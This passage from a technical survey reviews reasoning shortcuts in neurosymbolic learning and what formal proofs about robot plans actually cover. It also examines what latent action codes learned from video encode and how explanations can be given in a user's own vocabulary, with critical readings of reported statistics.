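The count shows which groundings are possible but not how often training finds a wrong one. Marconato and colleagues measured this for three methods of training networks through rules: DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. In one task, networks learned to add two handwritten digits with only the sum as a label. The training data contained every pair of digits, and the researchers kept 30 runs of each method that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of runs with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. No run had a shortcut when the network had to process each digit separately.

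They also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of images of real driving scenes, to predict four possible actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) using 21 concepts such as "road clear" and "obstacle". DeepProbLog guarantees that its outputs obey the rules, for example that a car can't stop and move forward at once. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number up to 100.

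| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Plus a penalty that spreads outputs over all concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Plus direct concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Plus both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts learned from direct labels alone | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Training on action labels alone produced better actions than most of the alternatives but by far the worst concepts. Someone who chose a model by how well it drove would have picked one with less trustworthy explanations.

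The concept score of 39.4 overstates the effect of shortcuts, though, because even direct concept labels raised it only to about 60. Some concepts are hard to see, and some labels were poor. For left turns, annotators had marked necessary concepts as absent in many images. The gap of about 21 points between the two scores is a better estimate of how much the missing concept labels lowered the score. The researchers also found that, for some actions, the network gave every scene the same set of concept values regardless of what was in it, just as a network might call every unsafe object fragile.

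### Remedies and their test results

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss, which Marconato and colleagues describe in their overview, estimates how many shortcuts a given set of rules allows, assuming that the network processes each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents an exhaustive search for wrong mappings and a procedure that adds constraints until no wrong mappings remain. Some rules cannot be repaired this way. For example, adding a constraint to "the sum of two digits" would change what addition means.

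The most obvious remedy is to label some of the predicates directly. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the addition task, where the training data included only 16 of the 100 digit pairs and never mixed even and odd digits. They processed each digit separately in every test, but this was no longer enough, and DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits. Adding direct labels for some concepts left the digit score at 0.1, as did adding a penalty for outputs concentrated on a few digits. Using both raised the digit score to 88.0.

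Reconstruction adds a decoder that has to rebuild the image from the concepts, as in Latplan, so the network can't give two different digits the same value. The middle column of the table of counts shows that this removes most shortcuts but leaves those that only exchange names. Reconstruction alone also left the digit score at 0.1, but combining it with the other two remedies raised the score to 96.2. With the Semantic Loss, no combination raised the score above 61.5, so a combination that works for one method may fail for another. In driving scenes, reconstruction is often impractical because the decoder would have to redraw whole streets.

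A newer method needs fewer labels. It stores a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes, and classifies new inputs by their similarity to these. With one example per concept, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on the version with even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on a logic task with simple shapes. The method relies on the network representing examples of a concept similarly, so it suits digits better than a concept like "fragile". According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, researchers have tried four remedies on the driving scenes in BDD-OIA, including direct labels and prototypes, and none removed every shortcut.

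Several tasks can also share the same predicates. When Marconato and colleagues trained networks on a few digit pairs with only the sum as a label, the digit score was 0.0 for all three methods. The score was between 37.6 and 78.1 with only the product as a label, and at least 98.3 with both.

However, the tasks have to differ in the right way, which is easy to misjudge. Four readings of the digits give the right sums and products for the overview's two training pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2), although the overview states that only the correct reading does. Order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication, so a network can swap 4 and 5, 2 and 3, or both pairs, and still get every answer right. A further task, such as deciding whether the first digit is larger, would exclude the three wrong readings.

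NEUPRO benefits from this kind of sharing because predicates such as "close" appear in several rules. Ye and colleagues also moved predicates learned in one task to another and report that accuracy stayed high. This is their best evidence for interpretability, since a predicate with the wrong meaning will often fail under a new rule. However, such a predicate would fail only if the new rule separated states that the old rules treated alike. They also don't report how many groundings fit all their labels.

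REASON's predicate labels would make a direct test straightforward. For the rule about holding scissors close to a person, a developer could collect images of all four combinations of "holding" and "close" and record the two predicates separately for each image. The three safe combinations matter most because they all have the same rule label. If "close" is false whenever the robot's hand is empty, the predicate also partly encodes "holding".

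### Models that signal uncertainty

When developers can't remove every shortcut, they can try to make the model uncertain about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and rewards them for grounding the concepts differently while still fitting the labels. It then averages their outputs. In a driving example from Marconato and colleagues' overview, one network treats pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse. They disagree about both concepts but agree about green lights, so the average is uncertain only about the concepts that the labels don't determine.

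A single network usually can't represent this kind of uncertainty. In the example of fragile and hot objects, averaging all 27 mappings makes each unsafe object equally likely to be "fragile only", "hot only" or "both", so each predicate is true with probability 2/3. If a network outputs these two probabilities and the program treats them as independent, the chance that neither is true is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%. The rule would classify an unsafe object as safe that often, so training pushes the network away from 2/3 and towards more confident values. NEUPRO multiplies separate predicate values in the same way, so a value near 1 doesn't show that the labels determined what the predicate means.

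NeSyDM, a later method, avoids this by using one network that fills in the concepts over several steps, so that one value can depend on another. It matched or improved on bears in tests of whether its confidence was justified. Developers can also use either method to decide which concepts people should label next. Agreement between networks doesn't prove that the grounding is correct, though, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

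### What a proof about a plan covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a written requirement. To verify a robot's plan, a program needs the starting facts, the operators for the robot's actions and the requirement. It then shows that every course of events the operators allow will meet the requirement. The requirement can apply throughout the plan as well as at its end. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on verifiable robots, gives the example of carrying a book to a sofa while avoiding a certain region, which is stricter than only requiring the robot to end up at the sofa.

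Such a proof is much stronger than a test, because it covers every case in the model, including those nobody thought to try. But its conclusion is conditional. In symbols, it establishes

$$\text{facts} \wedge \text{operators} \Rightarrow \text{requirement}$$

and leaves open whether the facts and operators are true of the world. Quartey accordingly describes robots whose behaviour people can assess "under the assumptions of their models". Quartey asks whether the robot understood the request, whether its actions had the intended effects and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality. A proof about a plan takes the answer to each of these as given.

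Suppose developers trained a kitchen robot with the rule "unsafe if fragile or hot", and it learned the shortcut in which every unsafe object is "fragile only". They now reuse the two predicates for handing objects to people, with two new rules:

- The robot may hand an object to a person only if the object is not hot.
- The robot must use a light grip on fragile objects.

Someone asks the robot for a steel pan that has just come off the stove. The network classifies the pan as fragile and not hot, so the planner proposes to pick it up with a light grip and hand it over. A verifier correctly proves that the plan complies with both rules, but the robot burns the person when it carries out the plan.

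Every line of this proof is valid, and an expert who read the rules and the plan would find nothing wrong with either. The only error is the premise "the pan is not hot". The old task could not have revealed it, because the robot treated hot and fragile objects alike there. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar case with an autonomous ambulance. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance stops correctly in ordinary traffic. Under a new rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it drives on when people are on the road.

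A network can also satisfy a requirement of the form "if P, then Q" by never outputting P. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut. For example, a vehicle whose network never outputs "pedestrian" satisfies "if there is a pedestrian, stop" in every scene. Some methods for proving properties of the network itself use a trained classifier to define words like "pedestrian". The proof then covers the scenes in which that classifier outputs "pedestrian", which may not include every scene with a person in it.

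NEUPRO can fail similarly without any shortcut. If Grounding DINO doesn't detect a person, NEUPRO can't apply its rule about sharp objects close to people. Ye and colleagues list missed objects among the system's limitations. They also note that it uses one still image from one viewpoint, so it can't represent a person who is about to walk into the robot's path.

Quartey's own systems address some of these assumptions while the robot works. One updates a three-dimensional model of the scene after the robot moves something, so the next plan starts from the new arrangement. Another learns skills that predict their symbolic effects as well as the movements, so the robot can monitor its progress and replan. These predictions also come from trained networks, so they need testing against the world as much as the original predicates do.

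A verifier can make that testing easier by listing the facts that each proof used. The handover proof depends on only a few, including that the pan is not hot. An infrared thermometer could check this before the robot lets go, and its reading wouldn't depend on the network's learned predicate for "hot".

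## Codes for movement and change learned from video

Most of the systems described so far learned from a robot's own records or from images that people had labelled. Ordinary video is far more plentiful, but it doesn't include the motor commands or button presses behind the movements it shows. Developers use latent actions in place of these missing commands. A latent action is a learned code for what changed between two video frames.

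Latplan's 128 action labels were codes of this kind, but they were learned from pictures in which only the puzzle changed. In a video, the camera may shake and people may walk past in the background, and a code for "what changed" can end up describing these changes.

### How a latent action model works

A latent action model has two networks. The encoder takes a frame $o$ and a later frame $o'$ and outputs a code $z$. The decoder takes the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame. Training reduces the prediction error:

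$$z = \text{encoder}(o, o'), \qquad \hat{o}' = \text{decoder}(o, z), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{o}' - o' \rVert^2$$

If $z$ could hold any amount of information, the encoder could copy the later frame into it. A codebook prevents this by replacing each encoder output with the nearest vector on a fixed list. A choice among eight vectors carries at most three bits, so the decoder has to get the scene's appearance from the earlier frame, and the code can carry only a little information about the change.

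In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a latent action model on 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games, with no record of what the players pressed. They limited its codebook to eight entries so that a person could play with it. After training, they kept the codebook and discarded the rest of the model. A player supplies a starting picture, which can be a hand-drawn sketch, and picks a number from 0 to 7. A larger network then generates the next frame.

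Players have to find out by trial what each code does. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller. They report that each code kept its meaning across different pictures, but they support this with example frames, not a measurement.

LAPA, the system that Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, applies the idea to robots in three steps:

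1. A latent action model learns codes from pairs of frames and then labels every video with them.
2. A vision-language model learns to predict the codes from the current frame and a written instruction.
3. The developers replace the layer that outputs codes with one that outputs motor commands, and train the model on a small set of recorded robot movements.

In a simulated block-pushing test, LAPA succeeded in 62.0% of familiar scenarios after training on 1,000 movements with recorded commands. The same network without the video training succeeded in 15.6%, and a version that had the real commands for all its training data succeeded in 77.0%. After the training on recorded commands, the model no longer outputs codes, so researchers can use the codes to study what it learned from video but not to predict what the robot is about to do.

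ViPRA (Routray, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a more recent system, also has a codebook of eight entries, but it assigns several codes to each time step. Training compares the movement of pixels between frames (optical flow) as well as the frames themselves. On four simulated tasks, ViPRA succeeded 69.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for LAPA.

ViPRA's encoder sees the whole clip, including later frames, so that its codes can distinguish picking something up from putting it down. This means the same two frames can get different codes depending on what happens next, and someone looking only at those frames can't tell why.

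### How many codes there are to read

A person can learn Genie's eight codes in a few minutes, but most robot systems have far more combinations. *LARY* (2026), a benchmark for latent actions, includes LAPA-style models that use sequences of 16 codes, each from a codebook of eight. LAFM, a robot controller presented in *Flowing With Purpose* (Machado, Chapin and colleagues, 2026), uses a single code from a codebook of 512. *ELA* (2026) describes a system that uses sequences of 16 codes, each with 6,561 possible values.

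| System | Codebook entries | Codes per step | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| LAFM | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| LAPA-style models in LARY | 8 | 16 | about 281 trillion |
| ELA | 6,561 | 16 | about 10⁶¹ |

Models with larger vocabularies often perform better. On two simulated tasks, ELA's success rate was 47% with 625 possible values and 83% with 6,561, but increasing them to 16,807 brought little or no further gain. Machado and colleagues found that LAFM did worse with very small or very large codebooks. Some developers have abandoned discrete codes, and *ReLAP* (2026) cites evidence that continuous codes capture fine movements better.

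Each of ELA's 6,561 values is a combination of four numbers, each with nine possible levels. If each number, like each bit of a binary bottleneck, tracked one aspect of the movement, a reader would have only four things to name, but training doesn't enforce this.

ViPRA's codes also depend on their place in the sequence. Routray and colleagues counted how often each entry appeared at each position, comparing upward with downward movements, leftward with rightward, and vertical with horizontal. Entries 0, 2 and 5 showed systematic differences that varied with position. A reader therefore needs a separate name for entry 2 at each position, and perhaps for combinations.

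### Why the largest changes enter the code first

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied a version of these models that is simple enough to solve exactly. A frame is a list of numbers, and the next frame is a sum:

$$o' = o + q + \epsilon$$

Here $q$ is the change that the agent's action causes, and $\epsilon$ is every other change, from sensor noise to people walking past. Both networks are linear:

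$$z = Co + Do', \qquad \hat{o}' = Ao + Bz$$

The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ contain the learned weights. The code $z$ is a list of ordinary numbers, short enough to limit how much information it can hold, as a codebook would. Ideally, $z$ would contain everything about the action and nothing about the other changes or the starting frame.

If the changes are unrelated to the starting frame, the training loss becomes

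$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (BD - I)(q + \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the objective of principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The loss contains only the sum $q + \epsilon$, so it doesn't distinguish the agent's changes from any others. The code keeps the changes with the greatest variance.

Suppose a robot arm changes the picture with a variance of 1, and traffic behind it changes a separate part of the picture with a variance of 4. If the code has room for one number, encoding the arm leaves an error of 4 and encoding the traffic leaves an error of 1, so training will produce a code for traffic.

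The results for different kinds of disturbance follow from this:

- **No other changes.** The code captures the action completely if it has at least as many numbers as the action.
- **Sensor noise.** Noise that is equally strong in every direction doesn't alter which changes are largest. In simulations, noise half as strong as the agent's changes made almost no difference.
- **Movement by others.** When it was half as strong as the agent's own movement, the code captured the agent first. When it was twice as strong, the code captured the others first, and no choice of code length kept them out.

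Even in the ideal case, the code may not be readable. The loss depends only on the product $BD$, so the code's numbers can be mixed in any reversible way if the decoder changes to match. One number might stand for "right plus up" and another for "right minus up". Such a code still contains all the information about the action, which is what Zhang and colleagues measure, but it would fail the knob test that Marconato and colleagues describe, because moving the arm to the right changes both numbers.

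### Codes that depend on the starting frame

Zhang and colleagues also show that information about the starting frame can leak into the code without increasing the error. In an invented example, an object moves along a line from $o$ to $o'$. A clean code would be the distance moved, $o' - o$. But the encoder could add half the starting position to this distance, and the decoder could add the other half to the code to predict the new position. A step from 2 to 3 would then have the code 1 + 1 = 2, and a step from 6 to 7 would have the code 1 + 3 = 4. The decoder would predict both new positions correctly.

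A person who tests code 2 at position 2 will call it "one step right". At position 6, the same code gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is one step left.

Data augmentation, or randomly altering the training data, removes this dependence. An earlier robot model called IGOR crops both of the encoder's frames one way and the decoder's frames another. The linear version replaces the crop with a random offset. The half-position in the code then no longer matches what the decoder receives, so it only adds error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best solution now has $A = I$ and $C = -D$, so the code depends only on the change and is the same in every scene where nothing moved.

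Expert demonstrations cause a different problem. If a demonstrator always closes the gripper on reaching a cup, the decoder can predict this from the starting frame, so the code doesn't need to include it. In simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less information the code contained about the actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend more varied, exploratory data. The absence of a code for "close the gripper" doesn't show that the model never learned the action, since the decoder may have learned it.

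Machado and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained LAFM's codes on several sets of videos, and the worst robot performance came from a mixture that included demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They suggest that LIBERO is so predictable that the decoder could work without using the code.

Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping movement by others out of the codes by deleting clips with heavy disturbances, such as a shaking camera, or by adding a few recorded actions. In the second method, an extra output has to predict the real action from the code wherever that action is known. Labeling 1% of the data with actions was enough in the simulations. The proof covers only an artificial case in which the labels outweigh everything else and the two kinds of movement don't overlap.

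Zhang and colleagues assume linear networks and additive changes throughout, and they leave codebooks to later work. Their analysis explains how codes can go wrong, but it can't predict how often this happens in a system like Genie.

### Camera and background movement in real videos

Machado and colleagues write that latent action models in practice capture everything that moves in a scene, including the camera and the background. They don't consider this a serious problem for robot datasets, where the robot causes nearly all the movement. But training LAFM's codes on Ego4D, a collection of videos from wearable cameras, gave worse results than training them on one consistent set of robot videos, which they attribute partly to the constant camera movement.

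*OneLA* (2026) also says a central difficulty is that codes can retain information about appearance and uncontrolled changes. The survey *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same mixing of controllable and other changes as a weakness of latent actions. Ye, Jang and colleagues are more positive, because a code for camera movement could help a robot navigate.

Codes learned from video are easy to misname. For example, a code that developers call "arm moves left" may also occur when the camera turns right, because both can shift the arm to the left in the picture.

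*CLAP* (2026) describes a method that ties the codes to a robot from the start. The method first learns a codebook from recorded robot movements, then trains a second encoder to match changes in video to the codebook's entries. A developer can decode each entry into a robot movement and watch it, but this doesn't show whether the second encoder matches a video of a human hand to the right entry.

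### Inspecting a code

The most direct way to inspect a code is to apply it to a starting frame and see what the decoder generates. Machado and colleagues applied codes from LAFM's codebook to the same image and drew the optical flow between the original and each result. Testing whether a code has the same effect on other images requires many starting frames. Routray and colleagues took ViPRA's codes from a clip of upward movement and applied them to the first frame of a clip of downward movement, and the generated clip showed upward movement.

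*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) shows why the choice of frames matters. The researchers successfully transferred a man's movement to a flying ball, so the latent action wasn't specific to people. They also applied a latent action from a clip of a man walking to a scene with two people, and only the person closest to the walking man's place in the picture began to move. "Whatever is in this part of the picture moves this way relative to the camera" would therefore be a better name for the latent action than "walk". Someone who tested only scenes with one person in the middle would not have noticed that the effect depends on position.

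These tests show how the decoder uses a code, but the encoder may assign it under different conditions, as in the LightsOut example with one bit for each button. A developer should therefore also collect the clips that receive a code. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) does this by finding the clips with the most similar latent actions, excluding clips from the same source video, which could match because they show the same kitchen. The clips in each resulting group share hand movements despite different objects and backgrounds, but the published groups are selected examples. The evidence would be stronger if people could sort a random sample of clips into the right groups without seeing the codes.

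For robot videos, developers can also compare codes with recorded motor commands. Routray and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate the commands from the codes, without changing the codes. Its error was 0.84 for the full system, 0.92 without the optical flow comparison, and 0.99 when the codes came only from videos of people. A lower error means the codes correspond more closely to the commands, but it doesn't mean that any single code has a clear meaning, because the predictor can use many codes at once.

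Mutual information is a useful measure for single discrete codes. It gives the number of bits that knowing the code $S$ reveals about a label $L$, such as the direction of a motor command:

$$I(S; L) = \sum_{s,l} p(s,l)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s,l)}{p(s)\,p(l)}$$

The mutual information between code and direction is 2 bits if four directions are equally common and each has its own code, and 0 if code and direction are unrelated. Developers can repeat the calculation with the room or the camera position in place of direction. A high value then means that the code may partly describe the scene instead of the movement.

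Genie's measure of controllability is easier to compute but less informative. It compares how well generated frames match the real video when the codes come from that video with how well they match when the codes are random. A large difference shows that the codes affect the picture, but codes that controlled only the camera could produce an equally large difference.

*Olaf-World* (2026) tests whether latent actions keep their meaning when the viewpoint changes. The researchers averaged the latent actions for each known control, once in first-person and once in third-person video, and measured how similar the averages were. With the existing model AdaWorld, a control in one view resembled many different controls in the other, so its latent actions did not keep a distinct meaning. With the new method, matching controls were similar and most others were not. Looking left and looking right remained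 partly confused, as expected, because turning changes the picture differently when the camera is behind a character than at eye level.

### Adding a codebook to a finished video model

All the models above learned their codes together with a decoder that could show what the codes did. V-JEPA 2, a large video encoder, has no such decoder. It learned by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of a video, so it produces no picture to inspect. In *Probing the Latent World*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, Liu tries to make this representation readable by attaching a codebook to it while keeping the encoder frozen.

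The codebook was trained on 48 short videos of five activities. For each video, V-JEPA 2 outputs 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. A trained layer shortens each vector from 1,024 numbers to 256, and the nearest of eight codebook entries becomes its symbol. The most common symbol among the patches represents the whole video. These symbols describe pieces of video rather than changes between frames, but a reader has to work out what the symbols mean in either case.

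Liu compared three pairs of activities, each chosen to differ in one physical respect:

| Activities compared | Videos with symbol 5 | p-value | Published mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling (grip) | about 100% and 90% | 0.00012 | 0.036 bits |
| High jump and kite flying (object shape) | about 100% and 90% | 0.00012 | 0.036 bits |
| Archery and marching (timing) | about 100% and 70% | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.117 bits |

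A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the symbols and activities were unrelated. With enough observations, it can be tiny even when the difference is slight. Mutual information measures the strength of the relationship, which is weak here. Liu compares the mutual information with the 3 bits that eight equally common symbols could carry. Symbol 5 was the most common in all five activities, so it couldn't be named after any one of them. Guessing between archery and bowling from the symbol alone would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For archery and marching, the figure is 65%.

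The comparison with 3 bits makes the method look slightly worse than it is, because a choice between two equally common activities contains only 1 bit. The published values also seem to be in nats rather than bits, since they match the percentages exactly when calculated with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the values would be 0.052 and 0.169 bits, or about 5% and 17% of the available information.

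A more serious problem with the p-values is that the tests treat patches from the same video as independent, as Liu acknowledges, although the real sample is only nine or ten videos per activity. A standard chi-squared test gives the published p-value of 0.00012 if each of ten videos per activity is counted sixteen times. If each video is counted once, archery and bowling differ by one video, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 1. Archery and marching differ by three videos, which gives p = 0.21 on the same test. None of the three differences is significant when counted this way, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

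Liu also reports that the mutual information was millions of times higher than with random noise as input. The ratio is this large because the value for noise was practically zero, which left the divisor close to the 0.00000001 that the formula adds to avoid dividing by zero.

### How much of the structure comes from the encoder

Liu argues that any structure in the symbols is "attributable entirely to V-JEPA 2's pre-trained representations", because the encoder is frozen and the codebook never receives activity labels. This is partly right, since the symbols can get information about the activity only from the encoder's output.

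But the information may not come from anything V-JEPA 2 learned. An outdoor archery range and an indoor bowling lane differ in colour and light, and even an encoder with random weights would preserve some of that difference. Liu concedes that the activities have such visual differences. Attaching the same kind of codebook to an untrained encoder would show how much the pretraining adds. The random-noise test doesn't show this, because it changes the input and not the encoder.

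The added parts also affect how the information is divided into symbols. In an earlier version, Liu averaged the patches at each time step before applying the codebook. Most of the codebook then went unused, and the difference between archery and bowling was not significant (p = 0.357). With the final design, the codebook collapsed under two of the three training settings Liu tried. The encoder was the same every time, so these differences came from the probe. The added layer is also trained only to move its outputs closer to codebook entries, which, as Liu acknowledges, can create separate groups where the encoder's output varies smoothly.

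Liu interprets the dominance of symbol 5 as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents physical structure common to all the activities, such as gravity and the way bodies move. A simpler possible explanation is that symbol 5 represents motionless background. Each video is assigned the most common symbol among its patches, and background may fill most of the picture in every activity. Marking on the original videos which patches receive symbol 5 would help decide between the two explanations.

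## Explaining an agent's decisions in the user's own vocabulary

After training, someone has to name every code learned from video, and sometimes no name fits, as with Liu's symbol 5. To avoid this, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) propose in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that the agent can compute with whatever representation works best, but should have a second set of symbols, taken from human vocabulary, for explanations and advice.

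### Why an agent's own symbols may not be enough

Researchers want symbols in AI for two separate reasons: efficient reasoning and communication with people. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that symbols a system learns for efficient reasoning will also work for communication. They compare such symbols to Wittgenstein's lion, which people could not understand even if it could talk. They cite the symbols in the work of Konidaris and colleagues as one example that may not make sense to people.

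They consider two alternatives. The first is for people to learn the machine's representations, which they call a poor way to design our future. The second is for people and machines to exchange raw material such as videos, recorded movements and highlighted images. They think this takes far too much mental effort in complex tasks, and suggest that the same burden may have led humans to develop language. Choosing between pairs of recordings is also a cumbersome way for people to convey rules and preferences that they can put into words.

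A robot and a person who handle the same objects will often need the same distinctions. Konidaris and colleagues' robot learned symbols for "cupboard open" and "light off", and DeepSym learned to separate cups from balls using only the effects of its own actions. These examples weaken the comparison with the lion, but they don't refute Kambhampati and colleagues, who claim only that learned symbols need not make sense to people. The overlap depends on shared actions as well as shared objects. A robot with a suction gripper might divide objects into smooth and porous ones, while its user thinks of them as light or heavy. A symbol that nearly matches a human concept can mislead people more than one that obviously doesn't. Silver and colleagues read one learned predicate as "Holding", but it is also true of any block high enough in a tower.

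The second vocabulary has to be grounded too. Kambhampati and colleagues want the grounding to approximate the user's own understanding of each word, and they expect any learned grounding to be noisy. For everyday words, developers can use existing object detectors, which were trained on labels from many people. For specialised words, they may need examples from the people who use them.

### One question, worked through

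*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that explains an agent's decisions in the user's own vocabulary. The agent's model of its task can be a neural network or a simulator, as long as a program can query it for the result of a given action in a given state. The user questions the agent's plan by proposing a different one, and the system explains what is wrong with the alternative.

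One of their examples comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent's plan is to jump over the skull, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The system answers in four steps (the concepts other than the skull, and the numbers below, are invented for illustration):

1. It runs the user's plan in the agent's model. "Move left" kills the player, so the system looks for a missing precondition. If the user's plan had been at least as good as the agent's, the agent could have switched to it.
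2. It runs the classifiers for the user's concepts on the state where the plan failed and lists the concepts that are false there. Suppose these are "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left".
3. It takes random walks from states in the two plans and finds nearby states where "move left" works. A real precondition must be true in all of them. In one of these states the player is not on a ladder and has no key, so the system drops both of those concepts.
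4. It reports that "move left" failed because "no skull on the left" was false.

The system names only one missing precondition, because research on explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers.

A concept can also survive step 3 by luck, especially if it is nearly always true. The system therefore calculates a confidence value. Let $p$ be the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true, and $q$ the current probability that it is not a precondition. Each further state in which the action works and the concept is true changes $q$ to

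$$q' = \frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1 - q)}$$

Suppose the concept "no skull on the left" is true in 90% of states, and $q$ starts at 0.5. The first success lowers $q$ to 0.45/0.95, or 0.47, so the confidence that the concept is a precondition rises to 53%. The confidence reaches 74% after ten successes and 96% after thirty. If the concept were true in 99% of states, thirty successes would raise the confidence only to 57%, because the concept would probably be true in all thirty states even if it were not a precondition.

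The classifiers also make mistakes, so the system doesn't drop a concept after a single contrary reading. If the skull classifier is wrong 1% of the time and detects a skull in a state where moving left works, the system's confidence in the concept falls from 96% to about 68%.

When the user's plan works but costs more than the agent's, the system looks for concepts that explain the cost. Sreedharan and colleagues added an "attack" action to their example to show this. The explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, compared with 20 for the agent's whole plan. The system estimates this minimum by taking the lowest cost it has seen for the action in states where the concept is true, so the action may cost less in states it didn't sample. It starts with one concept per step of the user's plan and allows more until the minimum costs add up to more than the cost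 of the agent's plan.

### Testing the search

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge* and two versions of Sokoban. In one version, each push of the box carries ten times the penalty unless the player has first turned on a switch. In the other, the penalty is higher for pushing from certain pink squares.

| Game | Base concepts | Who proposed them | Classifier accuracy | Confidence in the right answer |
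|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 10 for each of two screens | The researchers | 99.72% | About 0.5 for three questions, 0.86 for the fourth |
| Sokoban with a switch | 18 | Six students | 99.46% | 0.9996 |
| Sokoban with pink squares | 32 | Seven students | 99.34% | 0.998 |

The system also considered the negation of every concept. It found the expected explanation each time, but the researchers had chosen the *Montezuma's Revenge* concepts to cover the failures in question. Its confidence in that game, about 0.5, is less reassuring than its correct answers. If the search started at 0.5, as in the example above, the samples added almost no support for the right concept, and the system found it by eliminating all the others. This method works only if the right concept is on the list.

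In Sokoban, the vocabulary came from students who had played the game. The researchers merged similar answers, dropped four concepts they couldn't make sense of, and wrote programs to generate examples of the rest, so the classifiers learned the researchers' interpretation of the students' words.

The calculation also treated the concepts as independent, although many of the students' concepts overlapped or meant the same thing. If two concepts are nearly always true together, the system may name the wrong one.

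### When the user's words are not enough

If the search eliminates every candidate, or if no combination of concepts accounts for the higher cost, the system signals that the vocabulary is incomplete. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it could then highlight the relevant part of the picture and prompt the user for concepts that describe it. When an agent has more knowledge than its users, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest teaching people new concepts instead.

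The search can eliminate every candidate precondition even when the user's vocabulary contains the right concepts. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, classifier errors sometimes eliminated the correct precondition and left no candidates, so the researchers used the probabilistic search. The precondition may also be a combination of the user's concepts. Suppose a robot can push a box if the box is light or the floor is smooth. It will sometimes push a light box across a rough floor and sometimes a heavy box across a smooth one, so the search eliminates both concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a program can add combinations such as "light or smooth" without further work by the user, but in their experiments they added only negations.

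A more serious problem is that the system may not detect when the real reason is missing from its vocabulary. The rarest concept in *Montezuma's Revenge* was true in 0.05% of states, so its negation was true in 99.95%. Suppose the real reason is missing and this negation is irrelevant to an action but happens to be false where the user's plan fails. With perfect classifiers and a limit of 500 samples, the negation has at least a 78% chance of not being ruled out. The system would then give a wrong explanation with up to 56% confidence. A confidence threshold high enough to block it would also have blocked three of the four correct answers in the experiment.

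### What the user studies measured

In the first study, participants compared the system's explanation with a simpler one and chose the more useful of the two. For failed plans, the simpler explanation showed only which action failed and where, and 19 of 20 participants preferred the one that included the missing precondition. They rated its completeness at about 3.5 out of 5.

For costly plans, the plainer version listed the exact cost of each action. The main text reports that 16 of 20 participants preferred the concepts, but the appendix gives the number as 14. On a two-sided binomial test, 16 would be significant (p = 0.01) but 14 would not (p = 0.12). The published p-value of 0.03 matches neither count.

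The second study tested whether explanations helped people solve the Sokoban puzzle with the switch. When a player tried to push the box with the switch off, the game restarted and showed an explanation. One group read an explanation that named the missing concept, while the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
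|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The researchers had excluded another 12 people who didn't report looking at the explanation.

This supports Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that words take less effort than highlighted images. The saliency map included the switch, but players had to work out that it should be on. But the study doesn't show that people benefit from explanations in their own vocabulary, because other students had proposed the concepts and both groups learned five of them before playing. A test of that claim would compare explanations in a person's own words with equally clear ones in someone else's. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method by Soni that comes closer to this idea, because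 it groups users into types and learns which explanations work for each.

The players were also learning a rule of the game. The researchers could have tested whether the players understood an agent by showing them new puzzles and asking what the agent would do.

### Training with the user's labels

Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018), in *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*, used human words while the network was still learning its representation. In their experiment with real objects, a person wearing an eye tracker sorted things on a table, following instructions that named each object's colour and type. A program cut out the part of the video that the person was looking at and labelled it with the words from the current instruction.

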